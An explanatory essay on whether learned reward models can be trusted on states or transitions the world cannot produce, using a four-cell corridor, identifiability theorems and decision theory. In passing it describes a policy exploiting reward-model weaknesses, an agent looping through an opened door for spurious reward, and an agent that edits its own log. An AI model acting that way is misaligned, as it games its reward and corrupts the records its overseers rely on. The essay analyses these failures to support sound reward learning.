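# Should a learned reward model be trusted on states the world can never produce?

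## What counts as a state the world can never produce?

A reward model is a learned function that scores a situation or an answer as a stand-in for human judgement. Developers use one to train an AI system towards something that nobody can write down as a formula, such as a helpful reply or a tidy kitchen. They collect human judgements, fit a function to them, and then train the system to earn high scores from that function. The function returns a score for any input in the right format, including inputs that describe something that could not happen, such as a robot vanishing from one room and appearing in the next. Whether such a score means anything depends first on what "could not happen" covers, and people use the phrase for several different things.

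### How a reward model gets its scores

In the most direct method, a person rates each step with a number, and engineers fit the reward function to those ratings by ordinary regression. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) describes this as one of several approaches. For language models, comparisons are more common, since people usually find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to score either one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reports that even when annotators rate answers from 1 to 5, the usual practice is to reduce the ratings to a chosen and a rejected answer.

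Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from a public dataset. A user asked several models who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the user preferred that answer. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns the scores r of two answers A and B into the probability that a person prefers A:

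P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the formula gives a probability of 0.82 that a person picks the Ramaphosa answer. Training minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the person's choice. The loss is 0.20 if the person picked the Ramaphosa answer and 1.70 if they picked the Zuma answer, in which case the training step narrows the gap. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would also give 0.82, so only the gaps between scores carry information. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration (how closely its stated probabilities match observed frequencies) and the behaviour it leads to, rather than by its raw scores.

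Engineers often build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model, removing its final output layer and attaching a small layer that outputs one number. This construction includes no check on whether the input could ever occur.

The system being trained is the policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training usually maximizes the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the policy may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving.

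### A corridor with four cells

The remaining terms come from reinforcement learning, and a toy world can illustrate all of them. The world is a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4. An agent starts in cell 1 and has two actions, left and right, which move it one cell, except that left in cell 1 leaves it where it is. Entering cell 4 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other step earns 0.

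- A *state* s is a description of the situation, here the number of the agent's cell.
- A *transition* (s, a, s′) is a step from state s by action a to the next state s′.
- The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action. In the corridor every action has one certain result.
- The *return* is the sum of the rewards along an episode, where a reward that comes t steps after the first step counts γ^t times its value.
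- The *discount* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight to cell 4 collects rewards of 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0.81. An agent that turns back once on the way needs five steps, and its return is about 0.66.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) calls a transition possible if the dynamics give its next state a probability above zero, and impossible otherwise. A state or transition is reachable if it lies on some sequence of possible transitions that begins in a starting state. In the corridor, the jump from 3 to 1 is impossible. The episode stops in cell 4, which leaves three cells to step from, two actions and four cells to land in, so a reward function could score 24 transitions. Only six of them are possible. The other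 18 include (3, right, 2), even though the agent can get from 3 to 2 by going left.

Two reward functions can disagree on almost every transition and still favour the same behaviour. *Potential shaping* produces such pairs by choosing any function Φ of the state, with Φ = 0 where the episode ends, and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every reward. Let Φ be 1, 2 and 3 in the first three cells and 0 in cell 4. The straight walk now collects 0.8, 0.7 and −2, for a return of −0.19, and the walk with the detour gets −0.34. Both returns have fallen by exactly 1, the potential of the starting cell, because the potentials in between cancel. The straight walk is still better, and the same cancellation leaves the optimal policies unchanged in any environment. Shaping also changes the reward for the jump from cell 3 to cell 1 by −2.1, though no episode will ever collect that reward.

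### Five cases that are easy to confuse

Suppose all the training data come from an agent that only walks right. The step back from 3 to 2 is then missing from the data, but nothing prevents it, and a clumsier agent would soon take it. Steps and states that are possible but unvisited are *off-distribution*, meaning unlike the training data. They are also *feasible*, meaning that some policy could cause the reward model to receive them in the real environment. Collecting more data can fill these gaps. Skalse and colleagues point out that even an optimal policy may never visit many of the states it could reach.

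Some states are unreachable even though the transitions between them are possible. Suppose the corridor has two more cells, 5 and 6, behind a solid wall at its end. The step from 5 to 6 obeys the dynamics, but no policy that starts in cell 1 can ever reach either cell. The 15 puzzle, in which fifteen numbered tiles slide around a four-by-four frame with one gap, is a less contrived example. Two mathematicians proved in 1879 that sliding tiles from the solved position can never produce half of the conceivable arrangements, or about ten trillion of them. One of these is the solved board with only tiles 14 and 15 swapped. It looks ordinary, and a reward model trained on photographs of the puzzle would still give it a score. That score has no effect on an agent that stays within the rules. *Expediting Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating Knowledge About Temporal Causality in the Environment*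 (2025) considers two decision problems that differ only in the reward for transitions into unreachable states, and argues that Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the return of each action, will find the same optimal policy in both.

In the jump from 3 to 1, both cells are reachable and only the step between them is impossible. Wulfe and colleagues give a similar example, a home robot that teleports across a room. The robot could ordinarily be by the sofa or by the door, so someone who checked the states one at a time would find nothing wrong. They expect a learned reward for the teleport to be arbitrarily incorrect, because the robot never encounters anything similar in its environment. The case arises only when the reward function takes the next state as an input, so a function that scores one camera frame at a time cannot receive a teleport.

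Other inputs do not correspond to any state, reachable or not. A network might receive the agent's position as four numbers, with (0, 0, 1, 0) for cell 3. It will also accept (1, 0, 1, 0), which would put the agent in two cells at once, or (0.3, −7, 0, 2), which does not describe a position at all. Images allow far more inputs of this kind, since almost every random array of pixels is static and resembles no photograph. Similarly, almost every random string of letters looks nothing like natural text. Yet odd images can still reach the network if a camera breaks and sends static, or if a visitor holds a printed picture up to the lens. Learned simulators also make it harder to tell which inputs correspond to real states. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) observes that a flawed simulator may generate states for which the true reward is effectively undefined, and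 that nobody may know in advance which states these are.

The last case is a state inside the network. An activation is the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next, and researchers can overwrite it by hand. A network that receives only the four legitimate corridor inputs can produce at most four different activations at a given layer, so any other activation there occurs only if someone writes it in.

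Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved something similar for large language models. They studied steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Prompts are countable and activation space is continuous, so the activations that prompts produce are scattered points in that space. The distance between a steered activation and one produced by a prompt is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the network's weights, and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Finding one setting of the weights where the distance is not zero therefore proves that, with probability one, no prompt reproduces the steered activation. Even if the vector is designed to force a match at one token, the match almost surely fails at the next.

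This result concerns whether every activation has a prompt that produces it, while *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) concerns whether two prompts can share an activation. The result also covers only exact equality, so a steered activation could in principle be extremely close to a natural one. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from experiments. Mishra and colleagues searched for matching prompts in three open-weight models and found none, and the distances between steered and natural activations were well above zero, though no search could cover every prompt.

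### Impossible relative to what?

Whether a state is reachable depends on the starting states, the available actions and the dynamics. If the corridor floor becomes a conveyor belt and only steps to the right succeed, cell 1 is reachable for an agent that starts there but not for one that starts in cell 2. Likewise, sliding the tiles of a solved 15 puzzle can never swap just the 14 and 15, but a person can pry out those two tiles and switch them.

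When a robot learns from demonstrations by a person or another robot, differences in the actions available to each cause practical problems. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics* (2021) handles demonstrations containing steps the learner cannot make by measuring how far each one departs from what the learner could do. A yes-or-no test of feasibility would discard demonstrations that are nearly feasible and still useful. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the expert's infeasible step with the first step of a "bridge", a chain of moves the learner can carry out. For example, if the expert could leap from cell 1 to cell 3, the learner could study the step from 1 to 2 instead.

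The dynamics can also change. Engineers commonly learn a reward in a simulator and use it on a real machine whose physics differs slightly, so a transition with probability zero in training may occur in use. If someone builds a chute from cell 3 to cell 1, the forbidden jump becomes routine. Formally, even a tiny probability makes a transition possible. If the floor is slippery and one step in a million slides the agent two cells, the jump is possible, however rarely anyone sees it. And for most realistic robot tasks, according to the 2021 paper on imperfect demonstrations, the transition probabilities are unknown or hard to learn. Calling a transition impossible is therefore usually a claim about someone's model of the world, which may be wrong.

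### Strings and the events they describe

*From r to Q* (2024) treats a language model's state as the text so far and its action as the next token (a word or a piece of one), which the dynamics simply append to the text. *Hista and Numca* (2026) uses the same set-up and makes the entire vocabulary available in every state. Some policy can therefore produce any given continuation of a prompt, up to the length limit, and a user can type more or less anything as the prompt. If a policy picked tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000, its chance of producing one particular string of 50 tokens would be one in 10^250. That string will almost certainly never be produced, but it is still reachable. Lambert describes the standard training set-up more simply, with a prompt drawn from a dataset, the whole answer as a single action, and no state transitions.

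The sentence "the robot teleported from the kitchen to the hall" is a feasible input, although the event it describes is impossible. The reward model scores the sentence as a reply to some prompt. It deserves a low score as a repair report, and perhaps a high one as the opening of a science-fiction story. People can read two such stories and say which they prefer, so we can collect human judgements of the description even though nobody can watch the event.

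The distinction is harder to apply when a language model acts as an agent and the reward model scores a transcript of its actions, because whether a transcript is feasible depends on who can write to it. The environment writes part of the text, so its dynamics again limit what the transcript can contain. For example, a log line that records a move from cell 3 to cell 1 is easy to type, but it will never appear if the corridor and logger work correctly. A buggy logger or an agent with permission to edit its own log could produce it.

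For text, "unreachable" still has a few narrower meanings. Text in this set-up only grows, so no policy can get from the prompt "The cat" to a string that begins "The dog". Deleting a word is an impossible transition between two valid strings, like the jump from 3 to 1. Strings longer than the maximum length are also unreachable.

Some tokens are unreachable in a more technical sense. A tokeniser is the program that cuts text into tokens, and *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) calls a vocabulary entry "unreachable" if the tokeniser never produces it from any text. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (Purason, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) explains how this happens. If a tokeniser builds "information" out of "inform" and "ation", adding "infor" and "mation" to its vocabulary doesn't change how it splits that word, because its fixed order of merges still produces "inform" and "ation". The paper's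 test runs the tokeniser on a token's own text and checks whether the token comes back whole. If it doesn't, no typed string can produce it, unless the tokeniser has a shortcut that accepts whole matches without merging. When the researchers added 32,000 tokens to the Qwen-2.5 tokeniser in the usual way, an average of 10.5% of the additions across 70 languages were unreachable through merges, compared with none when they used their own method.

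A policy picks tokens directly from the vocabulary, so it can emit a token that no typed text would produce. The reward model will receive that token if the engineers pass it the policy's tokens directly, but will receive a different sequence if they convert the answer to text and tokenise it again. The reserved markers that separate speakers' turns are similar, because the software in front of a model may strip them from what a user types.

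## Can any amount of data settle the reward of an impossible state?

More data can settle the reward of a step that an agent could take but has not yet taken. But no amount of ordinary training data gives any information about the reward of the jump from cell 3 to cell 1 of the corridor. Skalse and colleagues proved this by working out, for each common kind of data, which changes to the reward function would leave the data unchanged, so that no learner could detect them. Their results assume finitely many states and actions, unlimited data, and people who choose exactly as the learner's model of them predicts. This is the best case, since real data are scarcer and messier.

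### What unlimited comparisons determine

Two kinds of change matter here. A *mask* of a set of transitions lets the reward vary freely on that set and keeps it the same everywhere else. Adding 50 to the reward for the jump from 3 to 1 is a mask of a single transition. An *S′-redistribution* moves reward around among the next states of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same:

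E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)], with S′ drawn from the dynamics τ(s, a)

Suppose the floor is slippery, so that going right from cell 2 succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. An S′-redistribution could add 10 to the reward for succeeding and subtract 10 from the reward for slipping, which leaves the average reward unchanged. An impossible next state has zero weight in this average, so its reward can change by any amount. Every mask of impossible transitions is therefore an S′-redistribution. In the original corridor, where each action has one certain result, the two kinds of change are identical.

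Now suppose people compare fragments, which are runs of consecutive steps that can start in any state and can be as short as no steps at all. The chance that a person prefers one fragment to another follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with returns as the scores and a number β for how consistently the person picks the better one. Theorem 3.8 of Skalse and colleagues states that comparisons of all possible fragments determine the reward up to a mask of impossible transitions. The proof compares a single step with doing nothing, which has a return of 0. If people prefer the step with probability p, then

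R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) · log(p / (1 − p))

With β = 1, people would prefer the step into cell 4 to doing nothing 73% of the time, which gives that step a reward of 1. They would be evenly split on the other five possible steps, which gives each a reward of 0. That settles the rewards of six transitions. The remaining 18 never occur in a possible fragment, so their rewards can be anything.

The formula works only because people make mistakes, and make more of them when two fragments have similar returns. Someone who always picked the better fragment would reveal the order of the returns but not the size of the gaps between them. This is why error-free comparisons carry less information than noisy ones, as Skalse and colleagues find.

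Comparisons of whole episodes determine less than comparisons of fragments. According to Theorem 3.9, whole-episode comparisons leave the reward of every unreachable transition undetermined. This includes transitions that obey the dynamics, such as the step from cell 5 to cell 6 behind the wall, which can appear in a fragment but never in a whole episode. Whole-episode comparisons also cannot reveal potential shaping if the potential is the same in every starting state, because the shaping then shifts all returns equally, as it did for the two walks in the previous section. Fragment comparisons would reveal it, since the first step would have a reward of 0.8 and people would choose that step in 69% of comparisons with doing nothing.

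### Why unvisited states are different

In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner watches an expert act and infers a reward that would explain the behaviour. Theorem 3.6 shows that the rewards in states an optimal expert never visits are more constrained than those of impossible transitions.

Suppose the expert starts in cell 2 and always walks right to the goal, so it never visits cell 1. If the true reward also gave 50 for every step spent pushing against the wall in cell 1, staying there forever would be worth 50 / (1 − 0.9) = 500, or 450 from one step away. Walking right from cell 2 is worth only 0.9, so an optimal expert would have gone left unless the step from 2 to 1 carried a penalty of more than 449.1. The learner can therefore infer the reward of 50 only if it also infers such a penalty. The expert's choice to avoid cell 1 is evidence about the rewards there, although many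 combinations of reward and penalty would still explain it.

Data from an expert that sometimes takes worse actions would determine more of the reward. If the expert has some chance of taking every action, it eventually visits every reachable state, and Skalse and colleagues show that a mask can then change rewards only on unreachable transitions. Potential shaping and S′-redistribution remain undetectable. A reward for the impossible jump needs no penalty to balance it, because no expert ever has the chance to decline the jump.

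### Opening a door in the corridor

Let R₁ be the corridor's true reward, and let R₂ be the same except that it also pays 50 for going left from cell 3 and landing in cell 1. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write a policy's expected return as a sum over transitions, where each term is the transition's reward times the expected discounted number of times the policy makes it. No policy can make the jump from cell 3 to cell 1, so its term is always 0. The straight walk therefore returns 0.81 under both rewards, the walk with one detour returns about 0.66, and pacing back and forth forever returns 0. R₁ and R₂ rank all policies identically, so an agent that stays in this corridor will do equally well with either.

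Now someone opens a door so that going left from cell 3 leads to cell 1. The agent can walk from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1 for as long as it likes. R₂ pays 50 on the third step of each lap, so the loop is worth

50γ² / (1 − γ³) = 40.5 / 0.271 ≈ 149

Walking to the goal still has a true return of 0.81, but an agent that plans with R₂ will go round forever and get a true return of 0. Its regret, the true return it loses by trusting the learned reward, is therefore the full 0.81. The developers could not have foreseen this from the closed-corridor data, because R₂ fitted those data perfectly.

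### When the dynamics change

The door is a special case of Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues. Let τ₁ be the dynamics in training and τ₂ the dynamics in use, and choose any number L(s, a) for each state and action. There is then a reward R₂, produced from the true reward R₁ by S′-redistribution under τ₁, whose expected value under τ₂ is exactly L(s, a) wherever the two dynamics differ. The proof needs two equations for each such state and action, with the probabilities and rewards of the next states written as vectors:

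τ₁(s, a) · R₂(s, a) = τ₁(s, a) · R₁(s, a)

τ₂(s, a) · R₂(s, a) = L(s, a)

Two different probability distributions are linearly independent, so the equations always have a solution. In the corridor, only going left from cell 3 has changed. The first equation fixes the reward for landing in cell 2 at 0, and the second allows the reward for landing in cell 1 to be any number, such as 50 or −1,000.

The theorem puts no limit on the size of rewards, and a small change in the dynamics can cause a large error only if rewards are large. If the door let the agent through only once in a hundred tries, the reward for the jump would have to be 5,000 to raise the expected reward of going left to 50. If both the true and the learned rewards had to lie between −1 and 1, the expected reward of going left could be wrong by at most 0.02. Developers who cap a reward model's output therefore get some protection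 against errors about transitions that rarely happen, but little if the door always opens.

Skalse and Abate show that, without a cap, even the smallest change in the dynamics rules out a guarantee. Their example is a robot on a grid, trained on a slippery floor. A move to the right ends up straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right with equal probability, and the other moves slip in the same way. One reward function could give 1 for any landing on the right, −1 for any on the left, and 0 for straight up or down. Another could give −1 for straight right and 2 for each right-hand diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. Both average 1 for a move to the right, so an expert would behave identically under either. On a dry floor, where every move goes straight, the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

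Every transition in this example is possible, since the slippery robot sometimes moves straight too. The ambiguity arises because demonstrations reveal only averages over landings. Theorem 4.2 applies to any data that can be computed from a Q-function (the expected return of each action in each state), including the behaviour of optimal experts and the standard models of noisy ones. Comparisons of fragments would distinguish the two grid rewards, because people would judge each landing on its own. In a world without chance, however, S′-redistribution and the mask of impossible transitions coincide, so the theorem covers comparisons as well. Even unlimited comparisons in the closed corridor would not have ruled out R₂.

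The theorem also depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, going left from cell 3 earns the same reward wherever it leads, and S′-redistribution cannot change it. This restriction loses no generality in one fixed environment, because a reward that depends on the next state can be replaced by its average over next states, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. But that average is calculated under the environment's original dynamics, so the two rewards may no longer be equivalent if the dynamics change.

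The corridor's true reward is for entering cell 4. A learner whose reward can depend only on the state and action would fit all six possible transitions perfectly by assigning 1 to going right from cell 3. If a trapdoor then opened in front of the goal and dropped the agent back into cell 1, the learned reward would still give 1 for every fall. Falling forever would have a return of about 2.99 under the learned reward, while the true return is 0. More generally, Skalse and Abate note that such a restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it too.

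### Learning from several environments

A learner can also watch experts who share a reward but act in different environments. Cao and colleagues assume that rewards depend on state and action, and that experts choose actions at random but favour better ones to a known degree. With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 400 unknown numbers. One expert's action probabilities give only 300 independent numbers, because they must add up to 1 in each state. The 100 missing numbers correspond to the value of being in each state, because the expert's choices depend on both an action's immediate reward and the value of the state that follows. A second expert with a different discount or different dynamics combines these differently. If the environments differ enough, the two experts together determine the reward up to a constant.

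In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) showed how to check whether experts "differ enough" by computing the rank of a matrix built from the dynamics and discounts. They also found that if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions, no number of experts can reveal how much they value it. Experts get the same weather whatever they do, so their choices don't show whether they prefer sunshine. Full identification is not always necessary, though, and the paper gives conditions under which two experts provide enough information to train an optimal agent for a third environment.

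The choice of training environments matters as well as their number. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two small grids with the same features in different layouts. A reward taught in one grid works in both, but a reward taught only in the other can fail in the first, because even unlimited feedback there leaves the reward ambiguous.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the dynamics for the expert's next demonstration. A robotics lab can easily change an object's weight or friction, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Their algorithm first cycles through all the available dynamics, then repeatedly picks the one expected to add the most information. It learned an equally transferable reward from up to five times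 fewer demonstrations than the comparison methods. After n rounds, the transfer error across the available dynamics shrinks roughly as 1/n. For other dynamics, the same rate holds only up to a bias that more data cannot remove. These guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action.

Villin and colleagues measure how much the expert's best policy would shift if the reward changed in a given direction. The shift is zero for reward changes at unreachable states, so no number of trajectories helps. Cao and colleagues also conclude that rewards at unreachable states are impossible to identify, because those states yield no information about actions there. A second environment can settle the reward of an impossible transition directly only by making the transition possible. An expert in the corridor with the open door would ignore the door and walk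 to the goal, which would rule out R₂ at once, but someone would first have to think of opening the door. If the jump is impossible in every environment the learner sees, the additional environments don't constrain its reward any more than the first one did.

### Choosing without knowing

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that most methods pick an arbitrary reward that fits the data and treat it as the true one. They propose finding each policy's worst loss across all the rewards that fit, then choosing the policy whose worst loss is smallest. That smallest worst loss also measures how uninformative the data are for the task. If it is too large, the developers must collect more feedback or accept weaker guarantees.

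In the corridor with the open door, the policy the method picks depends on the range assumed for the unknown reward. Suppose the jump's reward is between 0 and 1. If it is 1, the loop is worth 2.99, so an agent that walks to the goal loses 2.18. An agent that loops loses at most 0.81, so the method picks the loop over the walk, even though the jump's true reward is 0. If the reward could be anything from −1 to 1, looping could lose 3.80 and the method would pick the walk. The data cannot supply these bounds, and without any bounds every policy has an unlimited worst loss, so the method cannot choose.

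The same is true of any method that returns a single number for the jump. The number comes from the learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit the data equally well. Suppose the agent goes right from cell 3 and lands in cell 1. A learner that scores states and actions gives this transition a reward of 1, as with the trapdoor, while one that scores only the cell the agent enters gives it 0. Both fit every possible transition exactly. A neural network's answer depends on its architecture, its initial weights and the details of training, and is much harder to predict.

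A better bias cannot restore a guarantee that covers every reward, as Skalse and Abate prove. If two true rewards produce the same data, a learner with a fixed bias returns the same answer for both. If the two rewards require different behaviour, that answer must fail for at least one of them. A bias can still be right most of the time if it matches the rewards that people have. For example, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies rewards that can change over time. It builds in a preference for rewards that switch rarely or combine only a few features, and tests the results in a grid with newly blocked passages and sticky cells. In the corridor, a preference for rewards with few non-zero entries would reject R₂, since R₁ fits as well with one fewer. It would do so even if the jump did matter, say because the agent smashed a window on the way.

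People can supply the missing information if they are allowed to judge impossible cases. Nobody can demonstrate the jump, but an annotator can read a description of it and say whether it is better than doing nothing. The proof of Theorem 3.8 then applies to the jump as it does to any other step. If annotators are evenly split, the jump's reward is 0, which rules out R₂. This assumes that people judge hypothetical steps by the same standard as real ones. Annotators could also judge only a small share of the impossible cases. A deterministic world with 1,000 states and 4 actions has 4,000 possible transitions and 3,996,000 impossible ones. Annotators would have to guess which impossible transitions might become possible, and the learner's bias would still determine the rewards of those they didn't judge.

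## What would a calibrated answer be on an input that never occurs?

Suppose developers train a reward model on people's judgements of the impossible jump. Whether the model is right about the jump depends on what "right" means for an event that never happens. The usual standard for ordinary inputs is calibration.

### Calibration needs events that happen

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (Pikus, LeVine and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard definition of calibration. If a model makes 100 predictions with 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct, and the same should hold at every other confidence level. A single prediction is either correct or not, so the definition applies only to groups of predictions. Researchers usually calculate the expected calibration error by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap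 between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions.

A model's answers on inputs of probability zero can change in any way without affecting its calibration. Suppose a reward model for a home robot makes 1,000 comparisons. In 600 of them it is 80% confident and gets 480 right, or 80%. In the other 400 it is 60% confident and gets 220 right, or 55%. Its calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by the group's share of the comparisons, which is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. The teleporting robot stands by the sofa in one frame and by the door in the next. The model might give a probability of 0.99 that a person prefers this to the robot standing still, or it might give 0.01. Since the robot never teleports, this comparison is never counted, and the error is 0.02 either way.

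Engineers who expect a model to face a new mix of inputs sometimes reweight their test data, weighting each case by how much more common it will become. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that act as judges, notes that this requires the test data to cover every kind of input in the new mix and the correct judgement of each input to stay the same. A teleport has zero probability in the test data, so its weight would be its new probability divided by zero, which is undefined.

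### What could replace the frequency definition

For an event that never occurs, a calibrated answer could take at least three forms. A reward model could predict what people would say about a description or picture of the event. It could match the preference a person would hold after thinking the event through. Or it could reliably signal high uncertainty.

Predicting what people would say is the easiest of these to measure. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) compares a classifier's probabilities with the spread of human annotations for each input, instead of with one correct label. If 70 of 100 annotators prefer the robot standing still to the robot teleporting, the right probability is 0.7. This works even for a single input that never occurs, because the frequency is counted across people.

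People's answers may depend on how the teleport is presented. Someone who sees the two frames may assume that the video skipped and judge only the robot's new position. The same person might dislike "the robot vanished and reappeared by the door" but approve of "the robot got to the door instantly". In *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2009), people choose among descriptions, which the theory treats as small programs, so a person can rank two descriptions of the same option differently. This suits a reward model that receives only text, but it means that the correct score for the teleport depends on how it is described.

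A considered preference should not depend on how the question is worded. To form one, a person would need more facts, such as whether the robot passes through furniture, whether it could reappear inside a wall or someone's leg, and whether the stop button still works. A person who knew all this might give the same answer under any wording. The reward model could then be right or wrong about that answer, if people have such preferences at all.

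Developers could test a warning without deciding how good or bad teleporting is. They could show the model teleports and ordinary moves and count how often it flags each. It would be fine for the model to also flag feasible moves missing from the training data, since it wasn't trained on those either. But the flag doesn't supply a score, so an agent that receives a flag still needs a rule for what to do next.

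### Is there a preference to be right about?

Decision theorists have argued about a similar question since Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage wanted to derive a person's probabilities and utilities from their preferences among acts. For Savage, a state is a way the world might be, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. The derivation assumes the person can rank every such function, including the constant acts, which produce the same consequence in every state.

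Gaifman and Liu (2017) illustrate the problem in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* with Savage's own example. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. Breaking it into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good. The constant act with this consequence would have to produce a good six-egg omelet even if the egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu accept that the cook can imagine this, but doubt that the cook can take it seriously enough to rank it with the real options and give it a utility. An annotator who has to score a teleport on the same scale as a walk across the room faces a similar difficulty.

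John Broome's book *Weighing Goods* (1991) calls the requirement to rank every function from states to consequences the "rectangular field assumption". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains why more careful descriptions make the assumption harder to accept. Lemonade is better on a hot day, so a consequence such as "I drink lemonade" has no fixed value, and the theorist has to change it to "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But some function will then assign that consequence to a state with cold weather, which is a contradiction. According to the entry, it is hard to see why a rational person should have preferences about such acts, though Dreier (1996) considered the issue less important. Another encyclopedia entry, also titled *Decision Theory*, presents constant acts simply as a useful idealisation.

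Impossible causes are a separate problem from contradictions, and more like the teleport case. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, describes a gamble that delivers fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. No coin can control the weather, but Savage's theory requires people to imagine being offered this gamble. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* raises the same objection with a coin toss that decides whether there is a nuclear attack.

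Broome's paper introduces economists to an alternative developed by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which people keep their actual beliefs about what causes what. They rank propositions, and the ranking leaves out any proposition they consider to have probability zero. The desirability of a proposition p is an average over the ways p₁, p₂ and so on in which it could be true:

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ | p)

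Let p be "the robot was by the sofa in one frame and by the door in the next". Suppose a person who learned p would be 90% confident that the camera had skipped during a normal walk, which has a value of 0, and 10% confident that a visitor had picked the robot up and moved it, which has a value of −2. The desirability of p is then −0.2, a real preference, but one about faulty cameras and interfering visitors. If the person is certain that robots cannot teleport, "the robot teleported" has no place in their ranking, because the conditional probabilities in the formula would require dividing by zero. If they think there is even a tiny chance of it, they can have a preference about it, even if it has probability zero under the robot's dynamics.

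Gaifman and Liu keep Savage's framework but show that it needs only two constant acts, as long as the person prefers one to the other. These are enough to derive a utility for every *feasible* consequence, meaning one that some act produces with probability above zero. The result covers acts with finitely many consequences, which they think is enough for realistic decisions. They dismiss unfeasible consequences as a "pathological curiosity". Their framework still includes some acts that nobody could perform, because it lets people combine parts of different acts. The cook could rank "break the egg into the bowl if it is good, throw it away if it is rotten", though no one could do this without first checking the egg. But each consequence is possible in the state where it occurs.

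Gaifman and Liu list James Joyce's 1999 work among several that recognised the difficulty with constant acts. Joyce is a causal decision theorist, so he evaluates an act by what it would bring about. According to *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, theories like Joyce's can fit inside the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, so a causal theory does not have to rank everything that Savage's theory ranks. Some causal versions might still be too permissive for a strict critic of impossible acts, though, according to the post.

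People also seem to have real preferences about things that don't happen. Bradley and Stefánsson add counterfactual propositions to Jeffrey's theory because what someone thinks of an outcome can depend on what would have happened otherwise. For example, taking a gamble and winning nothing is worse if you turned down a guaranteed prize to do so.

*Weighing Goods* also argues against the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, replies that the argument does not defeat the view. If coherence is enough, two thoughtful people could have opposite preferences about the teleport without either being mistaken. But if Broome is right, one of them might be mistaken even if both have coherent preferences.

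People don't necessarily have a preference about every impossible event, but they can have one about many of them if someone fills in the details. A person asked about the jump from cell 3 to cell 1 of the corridor might reasonably say that the question makes no sense. But they would probably say no if asked whether they would pay an agent to step through a newly built door that leads back to the start. They can answer the second question because it describes different dynamics, under which the jump is possible.

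### Asking people before the agent acts

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, turned questions about hypotheticals into a training method called ReQueST. It first learns a model of the environment from past behaviour. It then invents trajectories (sequences of states and actions), asks the user to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and fits the reward model to the labels. An agent acts only after the user is satisfied with the reward model. To invent a trajectory τ, the method maximises

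J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

The term log p(τ) is the log-likelihood of the trajectory under the learned model of the environment, so a large λ favours realistic behaviour. J measures how useful a label would be, and the method uses four versions of it:

- disagreement among four reward networks, to find steps that the reward model is unsure about
- high predicted reward, to expose behaviour that the reward model wrongly favours
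- low predicted reward, to collect more examples of unsafe behaviour
- distance from trajectories that the user has already labelled

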